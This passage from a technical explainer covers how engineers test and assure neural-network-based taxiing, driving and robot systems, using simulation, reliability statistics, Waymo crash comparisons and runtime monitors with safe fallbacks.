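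After this, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, although it still typically strayed several metres. But it performed worse on the rest of the runway than after general retraining. The training set stayed the same size, so the extra images displaced others, and the share from between 400 and 1,200 metres fell from 40% to 10%. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might help. The drop in runway departures from 0.6% to 0.5% may be due to chance, since in 4,000 runs it would mean 20 departures instead of 24.

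They also took the network trained on random samples, added 20% more images to its training set and continued training. The success rate rose from 82% to 85% when the new images came from the whole runway, but fell to 73% when they all came from around the intersection. Adding images from conditions picked out by a cross-entropy search left it at 82%, even though the search had located the weak spots accurately, placing about 95% of its samples between 1,200 and 1,600 metres.

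The best version still failed 14% of the time, which Fremont and colleagues say is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. That figure may be too low, because the training images and the tests came from similar Scenic programs and used the same runway and simulator. A network could improve its score by learning what one intersection looks like in X-Plane, so a fairer test would use an intersection at another airport.

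Developers can also search directly for side effects of a repair. Lee and colleagues describe a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for cases where only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, and it could also compare a retrained network with the old one.

### When the search finds nothing

A single failed run shows that the simulated system violates its requirement, and anyone with the simulator can check it. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the system meets the requirement. In 82 of the ACAS X encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

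Suppose an aircraft fails only when each of four parameters is in a particular tenth of its range. Those conditions make up one ten-thousandth of the search space, so 4,000 random runs would have about a 67% chance ($0.9999^{4000}$) of missing them. A guided search does better if its score falls gradually as conditions approach the failure, but the score can't guide the search if the system works normally until all four parameters are in those ranges.

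### How often simulated failures happen on real vehicles

A failure in simulation may also be caused by a fault in the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked for this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they paused. The car came unsafely close to the pedestrian in 2% of the simulations. The team then recreated seven cases on a test track in California with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

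The two cases that were unsafe in simulation produced five unsafe runs out of eight on the track, including a collision. The five cases that were safe in simulation produced 14 safe runs out of 15. In the other run, the centre of the car passed 1.94 metres from the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Simulation was therefore useful for choosing which track tests to run, which matters because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. But eight runs of two cases are too few to establish how often failures found in simulation also occur on the track. The real and simulated paths also differed by the equivalent of 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst points, and the team concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

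Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found larger disagreements with a model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end system, in which one network turns camera images into driving commands, and a modular system with separate software for detecting obstacles, planning and steering. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while software inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. Real and simulated results agreed on the easiest course, but not in these three cases:

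| System and course | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator raised a false alarm in the first case and missed real failures in the other two. For the modular system, the cause was perception. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight runs in reality and in simulation. Mixed reality produced the right number of failures in every case, but it needs a physical vehicle and track, so engineers cannot use it for thousands of tests.

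These are small samples from a toy-sized car, and the wider literature does not settle the question. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies, of which only 61 reported more than one type of measurement, such as how realistic the sensor data were and how the car behaved. More realistic images alone do not show that a simulator will pass and fail the right systems.

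### World models as simulators

Developers have recently begun to replace hand-built simulators with world models, generative networks that predict what a machine's sensors will record after each action. Waymo (2026) announced one that generates camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). It can simulate events that are almost impossible to record at scale, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant, but the announcement includes no figures on how well its results match real driving. James (2025) reported that Wayve had launched a world model, GAIA-3, to validate its own driving software.

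In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo video model to test eight versions of the software that controls a two-armed robot. They compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials and found that it ranked the versions accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded.

It also found dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to shut it. The team recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

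*RoboWorld* (2026) likewise reports a ranking of eight control programs that closely matches real-world results, after only 100 hours of computation on one type of graphics processor. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that simulated and real results were strongly correlated on four tasks, but its simulated scores were slightly too high, whereas Veo's were too low. Such errors matter little when a developer is choosing the better of two programs, but more in a safety case, which may have to show that the failure rate is below a fixed limit. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) therefore calls for statistical methods that combine many imperfect simulated tests with a few real ones.

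World models can also produce failures that aren't real. In one of the Veo videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else. *WM-Cov* (2026), which studies world models for testing autonomous driving, warns that generated failures may be duplicates or break the laws of motion. It proposes that testers check that each run is valid and covers new conditions before they count it as evidence.

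## Working out how much testing a reliability claim needs

A set of tests without a failure still limits how often a system is likely to fail in use, provided that testers sample conditions as they occur in use and don't steer towards trouble. Suppose each trial has the same probability $p$ of failure, whatever happens in the others. The probability that $n$ trials all succeed is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

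$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. The result is a 95% upper confidence bound, meaning that if the true failure probability were any higher, $n$ trials would all succeed less than one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system meets the bound, because a run without failures is more likely to be luck if engineers had good reason to expect an unreliable system.

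To claim a failure probability below one in a thousand, a developer needs 2,995 trials without a failure. At 30 seconds each, the length of the TaxiNet simulations, these trials would take 25 hours. To claim a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a developer needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft some 342,000 years.

A single failure raises the first requirement from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. When there are more failures, engineers can estimate the rate directly and attach a margin. After Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on evenly spaced samples, the aircraft left the runway in 0.6% of about 4,000 simulated runs. The 95% margin is

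$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.006 \times 0.994}{4000}} \approx 0.0024,$$

or 0.24 percentage points. The true rate in those simulated conditions therefore probably lies between 0.36% and 0.84%.

### What DARPA's target for fewer trials implies

One of the Assured Autonomy programme's numerical targets was to reduce physical testing. DARPA put the existing need at 10,000 to 100,000 trials and aimed to cut it to a tenth in the first phase, a hundredth in the second and a thousandth in the third, which would leave 10 to 100 trials. These figures were illustrative, and bidders had to propose their own measures.

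| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |

An aircraft that left the runway on one run in five would still have an 11% chance of completing ten runs without leaving it. Ten such runs would therefore be weak evidence for a reliability claim, and almost all of the support would have to come from proof, simulation and monitoring.

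The few remaining trials are more useful for checking the assumptions behind that other evidence. The emergency-braking proofs, for example, assume a fixed maximum deceleration. Ten instrumented stops on a wet road would show fairly clearly whether that figure is wrong, but little about how often the car crashes.

Checking a simulator this way is harder because the same arithmetic applies. In the Californian track tests with a pedestrian dummy, the simulator predicted that all 15 runs would be safe, but one was unsafe. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such wrong predictions would be 28%.

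### The RAND estimate and what road data have shown

DARPA's briefing opened with a figure of 11 billion miles of test driving, which came from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. The report calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It compared the cars with US drivers in 2013, when there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

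| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the three tests for deaths would take about 12.5, 400 and 500 years.

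The arithmetic is sound, but the answers depend heavily on the assumptions. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. The 11-billion-mile figure applies to a car only slightly safer than a human driver. A car that caused 80% fewer deaths than a human driver would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allowed two deaths.

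Fleet size matters just as much, since ten thousand cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They acknowledged that allowing for uncertainty in this rate would increase the mileage needed. Their method counts deaths as independent, but one crash can kill several people.

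The number of miles driven on real roads has since passed the estimate for injuries. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. The published figures imply about 3 of these crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. A fleet that would average about nine could have only three by luck, but nine would still be roughly 85% fewer than expected from human drivers.

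Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report minor crashes, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. On this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. The judgements are subjective, and the researchers warn that reading every report won't be feasible as fleets grow.

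Neither comparison settles the question about deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately, and it counts them with serious injuries. The comparisons also don't contradict Kalra and Paddock's main point, which was to doubt that developers could demonstrate safety by driving the cars before releasing them, because Waymo collected much of its evidence while carrying passengers among other road users. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready, and the crash figures as a later check.

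### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Cars crash often enough that researchers can measure the rate with a large fleet, but flight-control software may have to be far more reliable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They then examined two ways to avoid such long tests.

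Developers can fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, which it might not, they would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version is wrong on one execution in a million and runs once a second. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong at once during an hour is about one in 100 million. If they always fail on the same inputs, voting gives no benefit and the probability is 0.36%, more than 300,000 times higher.

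Engineers cannot confirm by testing that failures are independent at these levels, because joint failures are too rare to observe. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on similar images could easily fail on the same inputs too.

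Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest. With Lorenzo Strigini, a colleague at City University in London, Littlewood gave a simple illustration. If engineers start by regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, then after $t$ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another $s$ hours is

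$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another thousand without failing. To justify a claim that the risk of failure in a ten-hour mission is one in a billion, engineers would need 10 billion hours of testing without a failure. They could justify it with less testing only if they had strong evidence before testing began.

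Despite these limits, measurement can still be useful for less demanding targets. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, adds that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

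A system that acts rarely is also easier to test than one that acts continuously. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received one input a day and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, they would need 1.32 years to test for the same one-in-a-billion target. An emergency shutdown system might act nearly this rarely, but a controller that steers an aircraft acts every second.

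### Combining earlier evidence with clean trials

Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only one or two beliefs that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

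Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that an aircraft leaves the runway on at most one run in 1,000. Proofs, simulations and a review of the training data have already made the engineers 80% confident that the probability of leaving the runway on any run is at most one in 10,000. They leave a 20% chance that it is higher and make no claim about how much higher.

The least favourable assumption puts the 80% exactly at one in 10,000, where a clean record is least likely among the good cases. It puts the remaining 20% just above one in 1,000, where an inadequate system is most likely to pass by luck. If $\theta$ is the initial confidence, $\varepsilon$ the one-in-10,000 level and $r$ the one-in-1,000 limit, then after $n$ clean trials the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

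$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-r)^n}.$$

With $\theta = 0.8$, this reaches 95% after 1,731 trials, compared with 2,995 in the calculation without prior evidence.

| Initial confidence in one in 10,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The table shows the method's weakness. Moving from 80% to 90% halves the testing, but nobody can measure either number, so a developer under pressure to finish has a reason to choose the higher one. At 50%, the method needs more trials than the ordinary calculation, so it doesn't always reduce testing.

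Engineers could meet DARPA's target with 100 failure-free trials only if other evidence had already made them about 94.6% confident before the first trial. The trials would then add less than half a percentage point to their confidence.

A single failure in testing reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable assumption then puts the engineers' 80% at a failure probability of zero, which the failure has ruled out. Engineers can avoid this by also stating a lowest plausible failure probability, but they have to justify that number too.

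### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling lets testers favour dangerous conditions, as a guided search does, and still estimate the failure rate in use. Testers draw the conditions $x$ from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then weight each failure by how often those conditions occur in ordinary use, $f$, relative to $q$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

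where $F$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an aircraft meets low sun at an intersection on one run in 1,000, leaves the runway on a tenth of those runs, and never fails otherwise. Its failure probability is one in 10,000. Testers who put low sun at the intersection in half of 2,000 simulated runs would expect about 100 failures. Weighting each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, gives the correct estimate of $100 \times 0.002 / 2000 = 0.0001$. The margin of error is about 19% of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need roughly a million runs to match that margin.

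The saving depends on knowing which conditions produce the failures. Suppose the aircraft also fails on one run in 10,000 in all other conditions, which doubles the true rate. The 1,000 runs in those conditions would probably contain no failure, so the estimate would be half the true rate, and the testers could not tell this from the results. If one such failure did occur, its weight would be almost 2 and the estimate would rise to more than five times the true rate.

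Simulators can also produce crash rates for complete driving systems. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 test episodes with the planning software of Autoware Universe. The simulated vehicle crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver. Failures this frequent are easy to measure, but the simulator gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects, so the figure leaves out perception errors. The high rate could also mean that the simulated traffic was harsher than real traffic.

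### Where the calculations break down

All of these methods count each trial as new information. Suppose testers complete 3,000 clean runs in 100 sessions of 30, with the same light and runway markings throughout a session. If those conditions decide the outcome, the 30 runs in a session will all pass or all fail. The testers effectively have 100 trials, and the bound is 3%, not 0.1%. In the Bayesian example, 1,731 clean runs grouped this way would raise the engineers' confidence from 80% to only 81%. An importance-sampling estimate based on 100 failures would have a much wider margin than 19% if those failures all came from three or four positions of the sun.

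Waymo's cars share software, so they can fail in the same way. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of them entered the same construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November 2026. After this and an incident involving police cars that were slowing traffic, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

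Waymo's safety figures could not have predicted this problem, because they compare driving only on surface streets, not freeways. A clean record supports a claim only about the mix of conditions in which testers collected it. If an aircraft fails on 0.1% of taxi runs in daylight and 5% at dusk, a test programme with 1% of its runs at dusk will measure a failure rate of about 0.15%. An operator who does a fifth of its taxi runs at dusk will have a failure rate of 1.08%.

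If the mix of conditions in testing differs from the mix in service, engineers can reweight the results, as in importance sampling, but only if they know the real mix and have tested each condition. If low sun at the intersection occurred on one run in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the earlier estimate would be five times too low. Prior confidence in a Bayesian calculation also applies only to particular conditions. TaxiNet's 0.6% could be too high for ordinary service, because many of the simulated runs started at sharp angles well away from the centreline. Test results would be an even poorer guide to performance in service if the system could recognise when it was being tested.

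Strictly speaking, changing the software resets the count to zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system. Retraining can make a network worse, as it did when TaxiNet's extra images all came from around the intersection. Waymo combines results from many software versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that these constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the total mileage. California had already restricted Waymo's freeway service in May 2026, and Waymo's cars continued to enter construction zones after the company made corrections.

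A Bayesian calculation can carry some of the confidence in an old version over to a new one. If engineers are 95% confident that the old version meets the limit and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, they can guarantee only 85% confidence in the new one. After five such updates, the guarantee falls to 45%. Importance sampling may also become misleading after an update, because testers chose the conditions to expose the old version's failures and the new version may fail under different ones. A system that keeps learning in service changes between trials, so strictly no version of it can accumulate more than one failure-free trial.

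## Adding runtime monitors and a safe fallback

Engineers must repeat a neural network's tests after retraining it, but part of the safety case can remain valid if it depends on other, simpler parts of the aircraft. An architecture called runtime assurance makes this possible. Its monitors check an untrusted component, such as TaxiNet, and switch to a trusted fallback before the system becomes unsafe. Engineers then concentrate their proofs and most demanding tests on the monitors and the fallback.

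*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea of runtime monitors with a safe fallback to the "simplex" architecture that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. In Lui Sha's 2001 version for aircraft, a simple, highly trusted controller backs up a more capable one that nobody can fully verify.

The standards organisation ASTM International has turned this approach into a standard for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as active, replaced a 2017 edition. It surrounds the untrusted component with four trusted parts. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor selects which component should be in control, a switch passes on that component's commands, and a recovery function supplies the fallback.

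According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the untrusted component's job requires. If a steering error could kill people, the monitor must meet the strictest level. In return, developers should be able to upgrade the network after certification with little new paperwork.

### When to hand over

A monitor must trigger the fallback before the aircraft leaves the runway, but not at every small error, or it will keep stopping the aircraft unnecessarily. It can wait only as long as the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno express this condition mathematically in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*.

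They start with the set of safe states, which here means every position on the runway. Some of these states are already hopeless, because an aircraft a few centimetres from the edge and pointing outwards cannot stop in time. The remaining states form the enforceable set $C$. For every state $s$ in $C$, there is at least one command $\alpha$ such that

$$R_P(\alpha, s) \subseteq C,$$

where $R_P(\alpha, s)$ contains every state the system could reach by following $\alpha$ until the next check, a time $P$ later. The monitor applies this test to each command from the untrusted component. If the command passes, the switch lets it through. If not, the switch substitutes a command that does pass, and the definition of $C$ guarantees that there is one.

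An aircraft that starts in $C$ therefore stays in $C$ at every check. This argument does not depend on the network, so the result holds even if the network performs badly or is replaced.

For taxiing, suppose the fallback brakes in a straight line with deceleration $a$. The runway edge is 10 metres from the centreline, and the monitor's own position estimate may be wrong by up to $e$ metres. If the aircraft points outwards at an angle $\theta$ and holds that heading, the network may keep control only while

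$$|p| + \left(vP + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)\sin\theta + e \le 10.$$

The first term in brackets is the distance the aircraft travels before the next check, and the second is its stopping distance. At 5 metres per second, with one check a second, braking at 1 m/s², a heading error of 10 degrees and a position error of up to 2 metres, the monitor has to intervene about 5 metres from the centreline. At 1 metre per second, it can intervene as late as 7.7 metres out. A real monitor would need a larger margin, because the network could steer farther outwards between checks and the wheels are some distance from the aircraft's central axis.

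The guarantee also depends on braking performance. If a wet runway halved the deceleration, the monitor would have to intervene at 2.8 metres, so one designed for a dry runway would act more than 2 metres too late. The proof is therefore conditional evidence in DARPA's sense, because it holds only if braking is as strong as assumed.

ASTM distinguishes the trigger threshold, at which the fallback takes over, from the outer bounds that the system must never cross. It also restricts operation to conditions where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one fallback can deal with it. If fog leaves the aircraft with no working monitor, designers must add another monitor or prohibit taxiing in fog.

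### What a monitor can watch

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four places to look for problems. Cofer works at Collins Aerospace, which led one of the DARPA teams. The examples below apply the list to taxiing.

| What the monitor watches | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The network's inputs | An image unlike the training images | A wrong estimate from a familiar-looking image |
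| Activity inside the network | A pattern that accompanied errors in testing | An error that produces an ordinary pattern |
| The network's outputs | A position estimate that jumps 3 metres between images | A steady, believable error |
| The state of the aircraft | Measured distance from the centreline | Trouble that has not yet moved the aircraft |

Output checks are the least demanding kind of monitor. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor from NASA and Boeing for a camera-based taxiing network. It checks that each output lies within a plausible range and uses temporal logic to ignore brief errors, which the steering would correct anyway. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for more than 10 seconds. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with a 10-degree error would drift nearly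 9 metres sideways in that time, so a 20-metre-wide runway would also need a faster rule.

He and colleagues also simulated runs from many starting positions to find a reasonable limit on crosstrack error. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. A monitor set at 30 feet would therefore have interrupted nearly every run.

Monitoring the aircraft's state comes closest to checking the safety requirement itself. A monitor can be much less accurate than a controller, so a trusted position sensor may be accurate enough to monitor the aircraft but not to steer it without the network. A satellite receiver with an error of 2 metres could not keep an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but it could show that the aircraft was still well inside a 10-metre limit.

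Input monitors can give the earliest warning. Torfah and colleagues propose learning one for TaxiNet from simulated runs. They record conditions that the aircraft can measure reliably, such as the weather and time of day, and label each short stretch of a run by whether the aircraft then strayed within the time the fallback needs to act. The monitor uses a window of recent data because TaxiNet may recover from a small patch of skid marks but not from a long one. The team advises against using the camera image, since it may be what has gone wrong. However, the monitor can only learn about conditions that somebody thought to vary in the simulator, so it misses the same hazards as the original hazard analysis.

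### The Collins demonstration on TaxiNet

Collins built its demonstration on Boeing's taxiing platform. The safety goals were to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to minimise unnecessary stops. Three conventional monitors estimated the crosstrack error independently of the network:

- The satellite monitor added up velocity measurements from GPS. This was the preferred estimate.
- The computer-vision monitor found the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It took over if GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrected the satellite monitor's position.
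- The inertial monitor added up acceleration measurements. It took over if the other two were unavailable, starting from their best recent estimate.

This order makes sense because small errors accumulate. A velocity error of 5 centimetres per second becomes a position error of 3 metres after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor can therefore cover a short gap but cannot guide a long taxi run.

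A fourth monitor estimated whether the camera image resembled the network's training data, to help decide when the network could resume control after an intervention.

A monitor selector continually chose the position estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then issued a normal, slow or halt command based on the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft can often avoid a full stop on the runway.

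The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software met them. These proofs can rule out logical errors, such as failing to issue a halt command when the selected estimate crosses the limit, but they cannot show that the estimate is correct.

To create a realistic defect, the team trained the network only on morning images and then ran it at 4 pm. Cofer's slides show this run first without the safety architecture and then with it. With the architecture in place, a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The monitors also intervened in another run, in which a network trained only on afternoon images was steering at noon.

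Collins Aerospace's videos show the effect of the defect and the monitors' response. Neither Cofer nor the company's project page says how many runs there were, how far from the edge the aircraft stopped, how quickly the monitors reacted or how often they stopped the aircraft needlessly. The videos show that the parts worked together, but a monitor that stopped the aircraft on every run, even when nothing was wrong, could produce equally convincing footage.

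A deliberately bad network is also a fairly easy test for the monitors, because its errors are large. A better experiment would turn the monitors on and repeat the 4,000 random runs in which a copy of the original TaxiNet left the runway 9.1% of the time. If the aircraft never left the runway, the 95% upper bound on its probability of doing so in a run would be about 0.075% under those conditions. The same runs would show how often the monitors stopped the aircraft when it was in no danger.

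### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

A confidence monitor needs a score for how unusual an image is and a rule for deciding when it is too unusual. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes conformal anomaly detection, a method from Vanderbilt University.

Engineers set aside part of the normal data as a calibration set, then choose a score that rises as an image becomes less like the training data. One option is the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. This error is higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

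If the $n$ calibration images have scores $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_n$ and a new image has the score $\alpha$, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{\text{number of calibration images with } \alpha_i \ge \alpha}{n}.$$

Vanderbilt used 5,841 calibration images in a test on airport pictures from Boeing. If 29 of the calibration images scored at least as high for strangeness as a new image, the new image's p-value would be 29/5,841, or about 0.5%, meaning that only about one normal image in 200 is at least that strange.

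A monitor that raises an alarm at every p-value below 1% will, by definition, raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary images. If it tests each image alone and the camera takes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, it will raise about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every 10 seconds. Even if it raised an alarm only for images stranger than all 5,841 in the calibration set, it would average about six false alarms an hour.

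The monitor therefore has to combine evidence from successive images. A simple way is to start a running total at 1 and multiply it by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$ for each new p-value $p$. A p-value of 1% multiplies the total by 5, and a p-value of 50% multiplies it by 0.71. Three strange images in a row, each with a p-value of 1%, raise the total to 125, while one such image followed by five with p-values of 50% leaves it at 0.88. If the p-values are independent and the images are normal, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

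This is one case of the formula Koutsoukos uses,

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.5. Averaging over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 avoids having to choose one.

Successive camera images are far from independent, however. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second moves only half a metre between images, so a skid mark that makes one image strange will probably make the next ten strange too. The autoencoder version reduces this problem by generating several variations of each image and combining their p-values into a value $M_t$ for that image. A second calculation then accumulates the results over time:

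$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + M_{t-1} - \delta).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. With $\delta = 2$ and a threshold of 20, ordinary values of $M$ around 1 keep the sum at zero, but five consecutive values of 7 raise it to 25. At 10 images a second, this delays the alarm by half a second, which the handover calculation has to include. Engineers choose $\delta$ and the threshold from data, so the 1% guarantee no longer applies.

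In the airport test, the system had learned to recognise aircraft and ground vehicles, and pictures of people served as the unfamiliar class. The detector achieved an area under the curve of about 0.85, meaning that, given one random picture from the familiar classes and one of a person, it would rate the person as more unfamiliar about 85% of the time. A monitor also needs a low false-alarm rate. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that gave 1% false alarms would detect only about a fifth of the people.

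Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A network may steer correctly past a new hangar and fail at an intersection that appears in its training set. Koutsoukos partly addresses this by giving more weight to the areas of the image that influence the network's output, so a strange cloud matters less than a strange centreline. Discarding unfamiliar images can itself reduce safety, and it made the SMIRK braking system miss more nearby pedestrians.

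### Monitors that fail together

Several monitors can fail together from the same cause. For example, water over the centreline or dirt on a shared camera could make both TaxiNet and the computer-vision monitor fail, but would not affect GPS.

The Collins monitors are diverse but not fully independent, because the vision monitor corrects the satellite monitor and either can supply the inertial monitor's starting point. Suppose the vision monitor follows the wrong painted line at an intersection and its position estimate is off by 3 metres. If the system accepts that estimate as a correction, all three monitors may give the same wrong position. ASTM requires the input manager to check that measurements are consistent with one another and with known patterns of behaviour. That check should flag a sudden 3-metre jump, but a slow drift would be harder to detect.

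### Complicated monitors and repeated switching

Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, since the monitor needs only a rough position and the fallback is a brake. Pedestrian recognition is different because a monitor that reliably caught missed pedestrians would itself have to detect pedestrians, probably with a neural network.

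Even a monitor with a simple rule can be hard to run on time. De Niza and colleagues tested a monitor on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for the untrusted component. The monitor checked each movement with a general-purpose logic solver, and the team could not establish a limit on how long the solver might take.

They therefore added a second safeguard, a short piece of verified code that runs just before each deadline and makes the drone hover if no command is ready. When the solver took too long, this code kept the drone inside the fence. The same safeguard would work for a network that stopped responding, but it requires a safe default command that needs almost no calculation.

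Repeated switching can also be a problem. If an aircraft slows whenever its estimated offset exceeds 5 metres and speeds up whenever the estimate falls below 5 metres, a little sensor noise will make it slow down and speed up repeatedly. Using two limits helps. For example, the aircraft could slow at 5 metres and resume normal speed only when the estimate falls to 3. ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching and requires them to prevent harmful jolts when control passes from one component to another. It also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed component. An aircraft with a bad network and a perfect monitor would be safe, but it would often be stopped on the runway.

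### When the aircraft cannot stop

A taxiing aircraft can brake as its fallback and a small drone can hover, but an aeroplane in flight has to keep moving, so its fallback must find and follow a safe path. The Assured Autonomy programme addressed this harder case in its second phase, using a collision-avoidance problem.

Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe the learned component in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. Given the positions, speeds and headings of its own aircraft and another, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units plans a detour around the other aircraft and back to the original route. They trained it by reinforcement learning in a simple two-dimensional simulator, over about a million encounters. They limited the simulated aircraft to turning at 3 degrees per second, although the real one, a Cessna Caravan, could manage 5, so that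 the Cessna was more likely to be able to follow any route the network planned.

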